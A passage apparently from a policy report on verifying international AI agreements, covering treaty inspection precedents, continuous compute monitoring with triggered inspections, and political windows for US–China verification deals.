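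Leklem and Maheshwari looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspect each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with many members, an international body does the inspecting about 47% of the time. These bodies, such as the IAEA with its cameras and seals, use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. Leklem and Maheshwari therefore propose making continuous monitoring of computing the main check on AI and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They would also let unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, because countries have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

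Miars and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and triggers like these, because deep access to models and training data would be harder to justify. Such agreements would leave out most of what the RAND scheme needs to determine what a data center computed.

The closest precedents for deep access are the American treaties with Moscow. The United States and China have never had such a treaty with each other, but such positions can change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals become more willing to agree when domestic politics makes the future uncertain, for example after a change of leader. Rivals that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive checks. Such an opportunity might last a year or two, less time than most of the instruments would take to develop.
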